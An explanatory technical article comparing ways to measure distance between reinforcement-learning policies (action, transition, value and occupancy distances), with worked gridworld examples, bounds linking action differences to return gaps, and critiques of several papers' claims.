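# Measuring how far apart two reinforcement-learning policies are: why no single distance suits every task

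## What does it mean for two policies to be close?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule it follows at any moment is its policy, which gives the probability of each available action in each situation. A policy distance is a number for how much two policies differ. Researchers use these distances to study what a training method produces, to push agents towards new strategies, to match a learner to an expert, and to limit how far a policy moves in one update (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020, *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*).

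Two policies can differ in the actions they choose, in what happens to the environment as a result, and in how much reward they earn, so there is more than one sensible way to measure the distance between them. Two policies that are far apart by one measure may be identical by another. *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2022) defines a formula for each of these three comparisons, and its 2026 revision keeps the same definitions. The formulas use a standard model of a task, which a very small example can explain.

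### A task and its policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose an agent moves around a two-by-two grid of cells surrounded by a wall. It starts in the southwest cell (SW), and its goal is the northeast cell (NE), where it receives a reward of 1 for every time step it spends there. The other three cells, SW, NW and SE, give no reward. The agent can step north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. If it steps towards the outer wall, it doesn't move. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

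One policy for this room, the "northern route", goes north from SW, east from NW and north from SE, and stays in NE. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Starting in NE, the northern route collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From NW it arrives one step later and collects 9, and from SW it collects 8.1.

The value of a state, V^π(s), is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows policy π. The expected return of the policy, J(π), averages these values over the possible starting states. This example has only one starting state, so J is 8.1. Nothing in the example is random, but in general the return has a distribution, Z^π(s), whose mean is the value. A choice that always gives a return of 1 and one that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability have the same value but different return distributions.

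Two further quantities describe what a policy does to the environment. The first is the distribution of the next state under the policy, which averages the transition probabilities over the policy's own choice of action:

P^π(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · P(s′|s,a)

Suppose a hesitant policy in SW goes north with probability 0.7, and east, west or nowhere with probability 0.1 each. The wall is west of SW, so going west leaves the agent where it is. The next cell is therefore NW with probability 0.7, SE with probability 0.1, and SW again with probability 0.2. You can't tell from the 0.2 alone how much of it came from staying and how much from walking into the wall.

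The second quantity is the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state:

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Some papers, such as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), leave it out, so their totals are 1/(1 − γ). For the northern route, the shares are 0.1 for SW, 0.09 for NW, 0.81 for NE and zero for SE. Multiplying each share by the reward of its cell, adding the results and dividing by 1 − γ gives 0.81/0.1 = 8.1, which is J again. The identity holds in any MDP, provided the shares are counted over state-action pairs when the reward depends on the action.

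Because the occupancy measure counts pairs, we can also recover the policy from it by dividing each pair's share by the total share of its state. This works only for states that the policy visits. The northern route never enters SE, so its occupancy measure has no information about what it would do there.

### Three distances

Let π and μ be two policies. Let p(s) be a set of weights on the states that add up to one, and let D be some measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The three distances are then:

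Action distance = Σₛ p(s) · D( π(·|s), μ(·|s) )

Transition distance = Σₛ p(s) · D( P^π(·|s), P^μ(·|s) )

Value distance = Σₛ p(s) · D( Z^π(s), Z^μ(s) )

Each of the three metrics compares what the two policies would do, cause or earn from a given state, then averages over states. Zhang and colleagues call them the distribution-irrelevance, influence-irrelevance and value-irrelevance metrics. These names are confusing because the first metric does compare the distributions of actions, and the plain names are easier to keep apart.

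"Value distance" can mean two things, so anyone who reads it in a result has to check which one applies. Its formula compares whole return distributions, which puts some distance between the sure payment and the gamble above. But when Zhang and colleagues test whether two policies are equivalent, they compare only the values V, which are the same for the payment and the gamble. They also use the plain difference between V^π(s) and V^μ(s) in their gridworld calculations.

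The transition distance compares where two policies lead one step after each state. Its long-run counterpart, the occupancy distance, applies D once, to the two occupancy measures. For example, a "southern route" goes east from SW and otherwise acts like the northern route. If D is half the sum of the absolute differences and the four cells are weighted equally, the transition distance between the two routes is 1/4, because their next cells differ completely in SW and agree everywhere else. The occupancy distance is only 0.09, because the two agents are in different cells for a single time step and then both stay at the goal.

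### The weights and the divergence

Each of the three formulas defines a family of distances, because p and D can be chosen freely. Two researchers who both report an "action distance" may therefore have measured different things.

The weights determine which disagreements matter. Suppose two policies both follow the northern route, but in SE one would go north and the other would stay. With equal weights on the four cells and the same D as before, their action distance is 1/4. With the northern route's occupancy measure as weights, it is zero, because neither policy reaches SE. This is an old issue in robotics. *Transient Diversity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2003) discusses a measure that Balch proposed in 1998 for comparing two robots' responses, and objects to weighting every perceptual state equally when a robot spends far more time in some than in others.

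Papers differ in how they weight states. Zhang and colleagues weight all cells equally in their gridworlds, while Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, weight the action distance by an occupancy measure. If the weights come from only one policy's visits, the distance may change when the two policies swap places. Michael Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing Policy Divergence for Personalized Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this by drawing states from the pooled trajectories of all the policies being compared.

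There are six common candidates for D. In the table, u and v are two distributions. The last column gives the value of D in a cell where the first policy picks north or east with equal probability and the second picks north with probability 0.9 and east with probability 0.1.

| Measure | Definition | True metric? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Largest difference in the probability that u and v give to any event; half of Σ of the absolute differences | Yes | 0.40 |
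| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | Σ u · log(u/v) | No: not symmetric, can be infinite | 0.51 (0.37 in reverse) |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Mean of the KL divergences from u and from v to their midpoint | Its square root is | 0.10 |
| Chi-squared divergence | Σ (u − v)²/v | No: not symmetric, can be infinite | 1.78 (0.64 in reverse) |
| Wasserstein (earth mover's) distance | Least cost of moving probability mass to turn u into v | Yes, if the cost of a move is itself a metric distance | 0.40, with the two actions a distance 1 apart |
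| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | Distance between the averages of u and v after a kernel function has mapped each outcome to a vector | Yes for suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian | 0.35, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 |

Peyré (2025) notes in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that the KL divergence is infinite whenever an outcome is possible under the first distribution but impossible under the second. This happens wherever two deterministic policies choose different actions. Fu and colleagues compute several measures for two policies that cross a five-by-five grid by different moves. The KL divergence is infinite, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2, its maximum.

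A more important difference is whether D depends on how near outcomes are to each other. KL, Jensen–Shannon, chi-squared and total variation compare probabilities outcome by outcome, so their values are the same whether the outcomes lie side by side or at opposite ends of the grid. Wasserstein distance and MMD do depend on nearness. Total variation is the Wasserstein distance when all distinct outcomes are treated as equally far apart (*Investigation of Alternative Measures for Mutual Information* (2022) sets out the relation).

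Choosing total variation or Wasserstein distance to compare returns can change the value distance drastically. Suppose one policy always earns 8.1 from SW and another always earns 8.0. The two return distributions do not overlap, so their total variation is 1, the maximum. Their Wasserstein distance is 0.1, which is surely the answer most people would want.

The same question arises when actions are amounts. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) had language models reconstruct hidden game-playing programs by watching them play. They scored each reconstruction by the distance between its actions and the hidden program's, averaged over the states that the hidden program reached in new games. They wanted a graded D because a poker program that bets 90 chips where the original bets 100 is nearly right, while one that folds is badly wrong, and exact matching would count both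 simply as errors. By their measure, the best model, GPT-5, closed 72 per cent of the gap between a simple starter program and the target.

The distances also differ in units and scale. An action distance based on total variation runs from 0 to 1, whereas a value distance based on differences in V is in units of reward and grows if all the rewards are multiplied by ten. In the gridworlds of Zhang and colleagues, D is the average absolute difference over all entries of a table, so with four actions, two deterministic policies that disagree in every cell are only 0.5 apart. If an action distance and a value distance are both 0.3, we therefore can't tell from those numbers which difference is larger.

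### An agent against a wall

Every cell in the two-by-two room touches the outer wall. Suppose the first policy stays put in every cell, while the second pushes against the wall, going west in the two western cells and east in the two eastern ones.

The two policies never choose the same action. In each cell, one puts probability 1 on "stay" and the other puts probability 1 on a push, so the total variation between them is 1. The action distance is the average of these values over the cells, so it is also 1, its maximum, whatever the weights.

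The transition distance compares the distributions over next cells. Staying in SW and pushing west from SW both lead to SW, and in each of the other three cells the two policies also lead to the same next cell. The two next-state distributions are therefore identical everywhere, so the transition distance is 0.

The value distance is also 0, since an agent that begins in NE collects 10 under either policy and an agent that begins anywhere else collects nothing. This depends on pushes carrying no penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 per push, the second policy would earn 1 less from every cell. The conditions under which one distance determines another need a separate proof. The occupancy distance is 0 over states, because both agents stay in SW forever, but 1 over state-action pairs.

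Real tasks also contain many situations in which an agent's actions change nothing. Fu and colleagues describe a simulated football match in which one player idles at the back while the rest of the team attacks. Random actions by the idle player don't affect play but score highly on an action-based measure of difference, so a training method that rewards difference could produce only this kind of variation. Kanervisto and colleagues ask in a footnote whether an agent whose action changed nothing has acted at all from an outside observer's perspective.

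The wall example also explains why this field accepts pseudometrics. A metric is never negative, is the same in both directions, obeys the triangle inequality (a detour through a third point is never shorter), and is zero only between a thing and itself. A pseudometric meets the same conditions, except that it can also be zero between two different things. Someone who cares about effects wants the distance between the idle policy and the pushing policy to be zero, but no metric on policies allows that, because the policies are different. The action distance, too, is only a pseudometric when some states have zero weight. With KL as D, it isn't even a pseudometric, because KL isn't symmetric. Zhang and colleagues still name KL as a typical choice, and for small tasks they add the KL divergences in both directions, which restores symmetry but not the triangle inequality.

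True metrics on policies exist. Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write each policy as a table of action probabilities and take the square root of the summed squared differences between two tables. For the two policies at the wall this gives √8, or about 2.83, again the maximum. The metric suits their problem of finding the optimal policy nearest to a set of observed and possibly mistaken actions, because there a wrong action counts as an error whatever it led to.

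One could also compare the policies' parameters, the numbers inside the neural networks that compute them. Parameters are easy to obtain but a poor guide to behaviour. Swapping two hidden units in a network, together with their connections, changes the list of parameters but leaves every action probability the same. Kanervisto and colleagues add that parameters cannot be compared across different kinds of algorithm, and that a change in them does not show whether the agent now behaves differently. Zhang and colleagues place parameters at the finest end of their scale, where two policies count as equal only if every number matches, and rate them as having no relevance to the task.

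## Does closeness under one distance imply closeness under another?

This scale runs from parameters to actions, then transitions, then values. Two policies with the same parameters always act alike, policies that always act alike produce the same transitions, and policies that produce the same transitions earn the same return if the reward meets a certain condition. None of these implications holds in reverse.

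However, trained networks are rarely exactly equal, and most policies that people compare are at best close. Closeness in actions limits how far apart two policies' returns can be, but the limit is loose when distant rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones. In that case, two policies whose action probabilities differ by one percentage point can have returns that differ by half.

### Equal actions, equal transitions, equal values

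Zhang and colleagues order the comparisons by fineness. One comparison is finer than another if any two policies that are equal under the first are also equal under the second. Every comparison is therefore finer than itself. The order is only partial, because two comparisons may exist where neither is finer than the other. The idea comes from earlier work on state abstraction, which groups the states of a task instead of the policies.

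If two policies π and μ give every action the same probability in every state, then their next-state distributions P^π and P^μ are equal, because each averages the same transition probabilities over the same action probabilities. The converse is false. For the agent against the wall, staying put and pushing have the same effect in every cell, so two policies can differ in how often they choose each action and still have the same next-state distribution. Comparing policies by actions is therefore finer than comparing them by transitions.

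The step from transitions to values needs an assumption. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, so that we can write it as R(s). The value of a state is then its own reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ · Σₛ′ P^π(s′|s) · V^π(s′)

If P^π equals P^μ, then V^π and V^μ solve the same equations. To show that these equations have only one solution, let M be the largest absolute difference between V^π(s) and V^μ(s) in any state. Subtracting one policy's equations from the other's cancels R(s) and leaves γ times an average of differences that are no larger than M. The difference is therefore at most γM in every state, including the state where it is M. Since γ is less than 1, M ≤ γM is possible only if M is zero, so the two policies have the same value in every state.

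Zhang and colleagues print the value equation without the discount factor γ, presumably by an oversight, and infer equal values directly from equal transitions. That inference requires the discount. Without it, we could add the same constant to every value and the equations would still hold, so they wouldn't determine the values.

Equal values don't imply equal transitions. In the two-by-two room, the northern and southern routes have the same value in every cell, but they lead from SW to different cells.

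If rewards depend only on states, two policies with equal transitions produce every sequence of states with the same probability, so their returns have the same distribution. The value distance between them is therefore zero whether it compares average returns or return distributions.

### Rewards that depend on the action

Two policies can have identical transitions but different values when the reward depends on the action. For example, a task might have one state and two actions that both lead back to it, with a reward of 0 for the first action and 1 for the second. A policy that always takes the first action has the same transitions as one that always takes the second, but with γ = 0.9 their values are 0 and 10.

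Zhang and colleagues left this condition out of the theorem in their 2022 preprint, so the theorem as stated there is false in general. They addressed the condition in the proof, where they treated state rewards and action rewards separately and acknowledged that the order fails for action rewards. The 2026 version includes the condition in the theorem.

They also suggest a fix for rewards that depend on the action only through the state it leads to. Let U(s′) be the reward for arriving in s′, so that R(s,a) is the average of U(s′) over the possible next states. The fix is to give the agent U(s) for being in s, which brings the task back to state rewards. In the two-by-two room, for example, we could reward the agent for the cell it moves into instead of the cell it is in. The value of SW would then be 9 instead of 8.1 for both routes.

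The redefinition is convenient but not strictly necessary. The expected reward for one step from s is

Σₐ π(a|s) · R(s,a) = Σₛ′ P^π(s′|s) · U(s′)

The right-hand side depends on the policy only through P^π, so the rest of the proof works as before. It also works if the reward depends on both the current state and the next one.

In a finite task, this repair can't be extended. If no function of the current and next state gives the right expected reward for every action, then some state has two mixes of actions with the same next-state probabilities but different expected rewards. Two policies that differ only in which mix they use in that state have the same transition probabilities but different values.

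Zhang and colleagues consider such tasks a minority of those that matter, but they don't support this with a survey. Penalizing an agent for effort is common, and it breaks the order whenever two actions with the same effect carry different penalties, as with a penalty for pushing against the wall. An impossibility result about flawed rewards also relies on penalties for actions. It is safer to check the reward function of the task at hand than to assume such tasks are rare.

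### Where occupancy and expected return fit in

The preprint's appendix adds three more comparisons. Two policies can have the same occupancy measure from every possible starting state, the same occupancy measure from the task's own starting distribution, or the same expected return J. With state rewards, the proofs give the following order, in which "→" means "is finer than":

actions → transitions → occupancy from every state → occupancy from the task's start → expected return

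occupancy from every state → values → expected return

Each arrow holds for a simple reason. The one-step transitions determine everything that happens later, including the occupancy measure from any start. Occupancy measures that agree from every state also agree from the states where the task begins. Weighting the state rewards by the share of time spent in each state gives the returns, and averaging the values over the starting states gives J.

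Zhang and colleagues also grade all these comparisons in a single column, from highest to lowest fineness. The column is misleading in two places. It places transitions slightly above occupancy from every state, but these two are equally fine. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the occupancy measure with matrices:

d^π = (1 − γ) · (I − γP^π)⁻¹ · ρ

Here ρ is the starting distribution and I is the identity matrix. If we know d^π for every starting state, we know the whole matrix (I − γP^π)⁻¹. We can then invert it and solve for P^π, as long as γ isn't zero. Two policies with the same occupancy measure from every starting state therefore have the same transitions.

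The column also places occupancy from the task's start above values, although neither is finer than the other. The northern and southern routes have equal values but different occupancy measures. The two versions of the northern route differ only in SE, where one goes north and the other stays. Their occupancy measures are equal, but the value of SE is 9 under the first and 0 under the second.

The difference between values and expected return in this second example matters in practice. The two policies are interchangeable if the agent will always start in SW, but not if somebody may one day place it in SE.

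Counting state-action pairs instead of states removes the need for a condition on the reward, at least for the expected return. However, this comparison separates policies that push against the wall from policies that stay, even if the reward doesn't penalize pushing.

### How many policies remain different

Zhang and colleagues counted how many policies remain distinct under each comparison in three small deterministic tasks. They started with every way of choosing one action for each state. The task called Random, for example, has five states and three actions, which gives 3⁵ = 243 policies, and all of them remain distinct when compared by their actions.

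| Task | Original policies | Distinct by transitions | Distinct by values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nchain | 19,683 | 81 | 63 |
| Upworld | 19,683 | 8,748 | 161 |
| Random | 243 | 108 | 82 |

The numbers fall from left to right in every row, as the theorem requires. This doesn't prove the theorem, because a comparison can have fewer groups than another without being coarser. For one comparison to be coarser, each group under the finer comparison must lie wholly inside one of its groups.

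The counts also show at which step the merging happens, and this varies a great deal. In Nchain, 99.6 per cent of the distinctions disappear in the step from actions to transitions, so most disagreements about actions don't affect where the agent goes. The next step, from transitions to values, removes only 18 of the remaining 81 groups.

Unlike in Nchain, many policies in Upworld have different transitions but the same values. In a deterministic task, the number of distinct transition patterns is the product, over all states, of the number of possible next states. For Upworld this is 3⁷ × 2² = 8,748, so the three actions lead to three different places in seven of its nine states, and two of the actions have the same result in each of the other two. These 8,748 patterns have only 161 different sets of values. A method that needs only the values would therefore waste most of its effort in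 Upworld if it distinguished policies by transitions, but very little in Nchain.

These are tiny tasks with deterministic policies. A neural network usually gives every action some probability, and a small change in its parameters changes those probabilities slightly, so two networks almost never fall into the same group. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is why we replace equivalence with distance. But the order of fineness applies only to distances of exactly zero, so we need separate inequalities for distances that are small but nonzero.

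### From nearly equal actions to nearly equal returns

Total variation is the easiest measure to follow through the whole calculation, so let D be total variation. In every state, the distance between the next-state distributions is at most the distance between the action distributions:

½ · Σₛ′ |P^π(s′|s) − P^μ(s′|s)| ≤ ½ · Σₐ |π(a|s) − μ(a|s)|

This is because a policy divides one unit of probability among the actions, and each action passes its share on to the next states. If we shift 0.1 of the probability from one action to another, at most 0.1 can end up in different states. In SW, shifting 0.1 from north to east moves the full 0.1 from NW to SE, while shifting it from staying to pushing west leaves the next-state probabilities unchanged. Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, prove the inequality for continuous states and actions too.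 Since the inequality holds in each state, it also holds when we average over states with any weights, so the transition distance is never larger than the action distance with the same weights.

The KL, Jensen–Shannon and chi-squared divergences obey the same rule, called the data-processing inequality. Wasserstein distance and MMD can violate it. Suppose a car is heading for a post, and one policy steers a degree to the left while another steers a degree to the right. The two actions are close, but if a single step of the task takes the car past the post, the next states lie on opposite sides of it. A distance that depends on how near outcomes are to each other can therefore be larger between the next states than between the actions.

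The occupancy measure builds up over many steps. We can write it as a balance of starts and arrivals:

d^π(s′) = (1 − γ) · ρ(s′) + γ · Σₛ d^π(s) · P^π(s′|s)

The same equation holds for μ. When we subtract one from the other, the starting term cancels and two differences remain. One exists because the agents were already in different places, and the other because their transitions differ from the same place. Let O be the occupancy distance and T the transition distance, with the states weighted by d^π. The first difference contributes at most γO and the second at most γT, so O ≤ γO + γT. Rearranging gives

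O ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · T ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · (action distance weighted by d^π)

Achiam and colleagues prove the bound on O in terms of actions using matrix inverses. Their version has an extra factor of 2 because they sum the absolute differences between occupancy measures without halving the total. Using the average difference between the two policies improved on earlier results, which used the largest difference in any state. A single state with a large disagreement could make those earlier bounds useless, even if the agent rarely visited it.

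The last step turns shares of time into returns. If the state rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, then

|J(π) − J(μ)| = 1/(1 − γ) · |Σₛ (d^π(s) − d^μ(s)) · R(s)| ≤ Rmax/(1 − γ) · O

The occupancy distance is the share of time that the two policies spend in different states. In the worst case, one policy spends that whole share in states with reward Rmax, and the other spends it in states with zero reward.

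Together, these steps bound the gap in return by γ · Rmax/(1 − γ)² times the transition distance, and therefore by the same factor times the action distance. The term 1/(1 − γ) is often called the horizon because it is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. With Rmax = 1, the factor is 90 when γ = 0.9 and 9,900 when γ = 0.99.

If the reward depends on the action, the bound in terms of transitions fails, just as it did for exact equality, but a bound in terms of actions still holds whatever the reward function is. Kemertas and Jepson show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the expected immediate rewards of two policies in a state differ by at most the total variation between their actions there. Adding this difference at every step gives a gap in return of at most Rmax/(1 − γ)² times the largest action distance in any state.

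The reverse bounds do not hold. At the wall, the action distance is 1 and the transition distance is 0, so no multiple of the transition distance bounds the action distance. A small gap in return does not bound the occupancy distance either, since two policies can get the same return while visiting entirely different states.

### Leave or stay

The actual gap can be large, as these bounds allow, even in a task with two states. An agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 for every time step it spends there. It can stay or move to a second state, which gives a reward of 0 and has no exit. Policy A never leaves the first state, and policy B leaves it with probability 0.01 at each step.

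Let γ be 0.99. Policy A collects a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Policy B collects 1 now and is still in the rewarding state at the next step with probability 0.99, so its value satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, which gives V = 1/0.0199, or about 50.25.

In the rewarding state, the action distance and the transition distance are both 0.01. In the other state, the policies cannot differ. The occupancy distance is about 0.4975, because A spends all of its discounted time in the rewarding state and B spends only about half of it there. The values differ by about 49.75.

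The gap is so large because leaving is permanent and B has many opportunities to do it. On average B leaves after 100 steps, and 100 steps is also the horizon. The result changes completely when the horizon is shorter or longer, although the two policies remain exactly the same:

| Discount factor γ | Horizon | Value of A | Value of B | Occupancy distance | Gap in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
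| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9.17 | 0.083 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.25 | 0.497 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90.99 | 0.909 | 909.01 |

The example also shows that no smaller horizon factor would be valid for every task. The bound on the occupancy distance holds with the states weighted by either policy's visits. With B's visits, the average action distance is 0.01 × 0.5025 = 0.005025. Multiplying by γ/(1 − γ) = 99 gives 0.4975, which is exactly the occupancy distance. The bound on the return is also exact here, since 100 × 0.4975 = 49.75. With A's visits, the bound on the occupancy distance is 0.99, about twice the true figure. In many tasks, the true gap will be far below the bound.

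The order of fineness determines only which distances must be zero when another is zero, not which distance is larger. The action comparison is the finest of all, yet in leave-or-stay the action distance is 0.01 and the occupancy distance is fifty times larger. At the wall, the action distance was the larger one. We can't tell from an action distance of 0.01 how much the returns differ until we also know the horizon and what a rare action can lead to.

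### Why the horizon counts twice

The combined factor contains the square of the horizon, and an identity from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, helps to explain it. The advantage A^π(s,a) is what the agent gains, compared with V^π(s), if it takes action a once and follows π from then on. The performance difference lemma states that

J(μ) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d^μ(s) · Σₐ μ(a|s) · A^π(s,a)

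This is an equality, not a bound. In words, we let μ choose the actions, record how much better or worse each choice is than following π from that point, and add up the results.

In leave-or-stay with γ = 0.99, let π be A and μ be B. Leaving earns 1 and then nothing, while continuing with A earns 100, so the advantage of leaving is −99. B spends 0.5025 of its discounted time in a state where it can leave, and it leaves with probability 0.01 at each step there. The lemma therefore gives 100 × 0.5025 × 0.01 × (−99) = −49.75, which matches B's return minus A's.

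The horizon enters this product twice. It is the factor of 100, because the agent has a chance to leave at each step. It also determines the size of the advantage, because a mistake that can't be undone loses all the reward the agent would have collected afterwards. The gap therefore depends as much on how easily the agent recovers as on how often it deviates. If the agent could return to the rewarding state one step later, each mistake would lose about 1 unit of reward instead of 99, and the total gap would grow linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically.

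The lemma is awkward to use in practice because it weights states by the visits of μ, the policy about which we often know least. Achiam and colleagues replace these weights with the visits of π and bound the error this causes. Their estimate of the gap is the same expression with d^π in place of d^μ, and the true gap differs from the estimate by at most

2γε/(1 − γ)² · (action distance weighted by d^π)

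where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of μ's average advantage relative to π. When the two policies are close, ε is itself small, because μ seldom chooses an action that π would not. The error therefore shrinks with the square of the action distance. The estimate shrinks only in proportion to it.

Confusing the error with the gap leads to a false result. In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) study agents that act on images and see distracting pixels when tested. They treat an agent's behaviour with and without the distractions as two policies in the same task, and they state a bound on the whole gap in return that is proportional to the square of the largest action distance. If B leaves with probability 0.0001 and γ is still 0.99, the gap in return is about 0.98, but their formula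 allows at most about 0.02.

In the same case, weighting by A's visits gives an estimated loss of 0.99, which misses the true gap by about 0.01, within the 0.02. So the squared term bounds the estimate's error but not the gap itself. The broader argument of Sun and colleagues, that consistent actions limit the loss of return, still follows from the linear bound. But halving the action distance only halves the guaranteed limit, whereas their formula would divide it by four.

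### When the bounds are informative

Total variation can't exceed 1, so a bound on the occupancy distance is uninformative once it reaches 1. This happens when the average action distance is just over 0.01 for γ = 0.99, or about 0.001 for γ = 0.999.

Many training methods limit the KL divergence between policies instead of total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, but this bound is loose for small distances. In the paying state, the KL divergence from A to B is about 0.01, so the bound is about 0.07, seven times the true total variation. The KL divergence from B to A is infinite because B sometimes takes an action that A never takes, so in that direction the inequality gives no limit on total variation.

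Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots with γ = 0.995 and limited the average KL divergence of each update to 0.01. That limit keeps the average action distance at or below 0.07. Multiplying by 0.995/0.005 = 199 gives an upper bound of 14 on the occupancy distance, which is no restriction. They acknowledge that the penalties in their theory are steep when γ is close to 1, and that following them strictly would make the steps very small. The theory explains why limiting the action distance is sensible, but at such settings it doesn't guarantee that any particular update is safe.

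The bounds also require weighting states by how often one of the two policies visits them. Suppose we add 98 states to leave-or-stay that neither policy enters and in which the two agree. If we weight all 100 states equally, the action distance falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, but the return from the paying state still differs by 49.75. To restore the bound, we must multiply by the largest ratio between a state's share of visits and its weight, which is 100 here. A ratio of the same kind appears in Kakade and Langford's guarantee on how far a policy can be from optimal, where it measures how badly the states used in training match those an optimal policy would visit.

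Weighting all states equally is therefore a poor basis for predicting returns in a large task, unless the policies visit the states about equally often. It is less of a problem if the question is what would happen from any state, because the answer shouldn't depend on where one policy usually goes.

Some tasks have no discount, and the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited time. The factor γ/(1 − γ) has no finite value when γ is 1, so a bound requires some other limit on how small differences accumulate. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a corresponding bound on the long-run shares of time, assuming the process is ergodic. Roughly, this means that the agent can always get back to any state and that its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started. Leave-or-stay violates this assumption because the agent can't return from the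 second state. A always stays in the paying state, while B eventually leaves it for good, so the long-run occupancy distance is 1 for any positive probability of leaving, even one in a billion.

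## Where does each distance mislead in a gridworld?

Leave-or-stay has only two states, and its policies can differ in only one of them. In a grid of 25 cells, two policies can also take different routes to the same goal, diverge at a single doorway, disagree only in cells that neither enters, or differ in the one action that earns the reward. Kanervisto and colleagues drew the first three cases as five-by-five grids. Zhang and colleagues reused two of them, which they call Distinct Policies and Doorway, and added the fourth, which they call Key Action. Each distance misleads in at least one of these grids.

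In the grids of Zhang and colleagues, the agent starts in the lower-left cell, the goal is in the upper right, and the four actions are up, down, left and right. To get exact numbers, we use a simple layout for each case and set γ to 0.9. Except in Key Action, the agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, and it then stays there.

### What one disagreement adds

In these grids, Zhang and colleagues' average covers 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 action probabilities. If two deterministic policies choose different actions in a cell, two of these probabilities differ by 1 each, so the cell adds 2/100 = 0.02 to the action distance, whether it contains the only door in the grid or lies in a corner that no agent visits.

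The table for the transition distance has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 entries, which is enough for each cell's four neighbours and the cell itself. If the two policies move to different cells from the same starting cell, that starting cell adds 2/125 = 0.016 to the distance. The value distance is the average absolute difference in value over the 25 cells. For the occupancy distance, we can again use half the sum of the absolute differences.

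| Layout | Action distance | Transition distance | Occupancy distance | Value distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes | 0.32 | 0.256 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Door | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Sealed room | 0.18 | 0.144 | 0 | 0 |
| Key action | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

In every row, the transition distance is exactly four fifths of the action distance. This ratio comes only from the size of the tables. In these layouts, different actions always lead to different cells, so the two distances contain the same information. They contain different information only where two actions have the same effect, as when an agent is against a wall.

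Averaging also makes the result depend on the size of the grid. In a 50-by-50 grid, a single disagreement would add 0.0002 to the action distance. Kanervisto and colleagues add up the differences instead, so a disagreement counts as 2 whatever the grid's size, but this still gives every cell the same importance.

### Two routes to the same goal

Suppose one policy goes up whenever it can and otherwise right, while another goes right whenever it can and otherwise up. From the start, the first follows the left and top edges, and the second follows the bottom and right edges. Both reach the goal in eight moves.

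The policies disagree in the 16 cells outside the top row and the right-hand column. This gives an action distance of 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 and a transition distance of 16 × 0.016 = 0.256. The agents are in different cells from time step 1 to 7, so the occupancy distance is γ − γ⁸ = 0.47. The value distance is zero, because both policies take a shortest route from every cell.

Kanervisto and colleagues use this case to argue against comparing policies by return, which cannot distinguish two policies that are equally good in different ways. The objection is sound if we want to know what the agents do or need a second policy as a backup. For example, an obstacle on the top edge would block the first policy but not the second. If we only want to predict the return in the grid as it stands, zero is the correct distance, and the other three distances are above zero because of a difference that doesn't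 affect the return.

### A door and a sealed room

Now suppose a wall separates the two left-hand columns from the rest of the grid, with one opening in the top row. Both policies lead the agent to the cell in front of the opening. There, one policy moves the agent right, through the opening, and it reaches the goal three moves later. The other sends it left, and the agent keeps returning to the same cell and going left again, so it never gets through. The policies choose the same action in every other cell.

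The policies now disagree only at the door, so the action distance is 0.02, a sixteenth of what it was for the two policies that both reached the goal. The returns from the start are now 0.48 and 0. The value distance is 0.25, because the decision at the door determines the value of all ten cells on the left. From time step 6 onwards the agents are always on opposite sides of the barrier, so the occupancy distance is γ⁶ = 0.53.

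The preprint uses Doorway to show that the action distance can miss a difference in dynamics and outcome, and recommends the transition distance as a "sweet" intermediate point. But the exact transition distance has the same weakness here, because it compares only the next cell, which is the same for both agents in 24 of the 25 cells. The occupancy distance is large because it includes where the agents go beyond the door.

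Sampling could hide this weakness. Zhang and colleagues estimated their transition tables from 10,000 episodes per policy instead of calculating them. An agent that never goes through the door provides no data about the cells behind it, so the values used to fill in the table for those cells can create a difference that the formula itself wouldn't produce.

Kanervisto and colleagues' case of unreachable states leads to the opposite error. Suppose walls seal off a three-by-three room in the lower right corner. The policies agree everywhere outside the room, but inside it one always goes up and the other always goes down. Neither agent can enter the room, so an observer would see no difference between them, and their occupancy distance is zero. Yet the nine disagreements give an action distance of 0.18, nine times the distance at the door. The transition distance, 0.144, is just as misleading.

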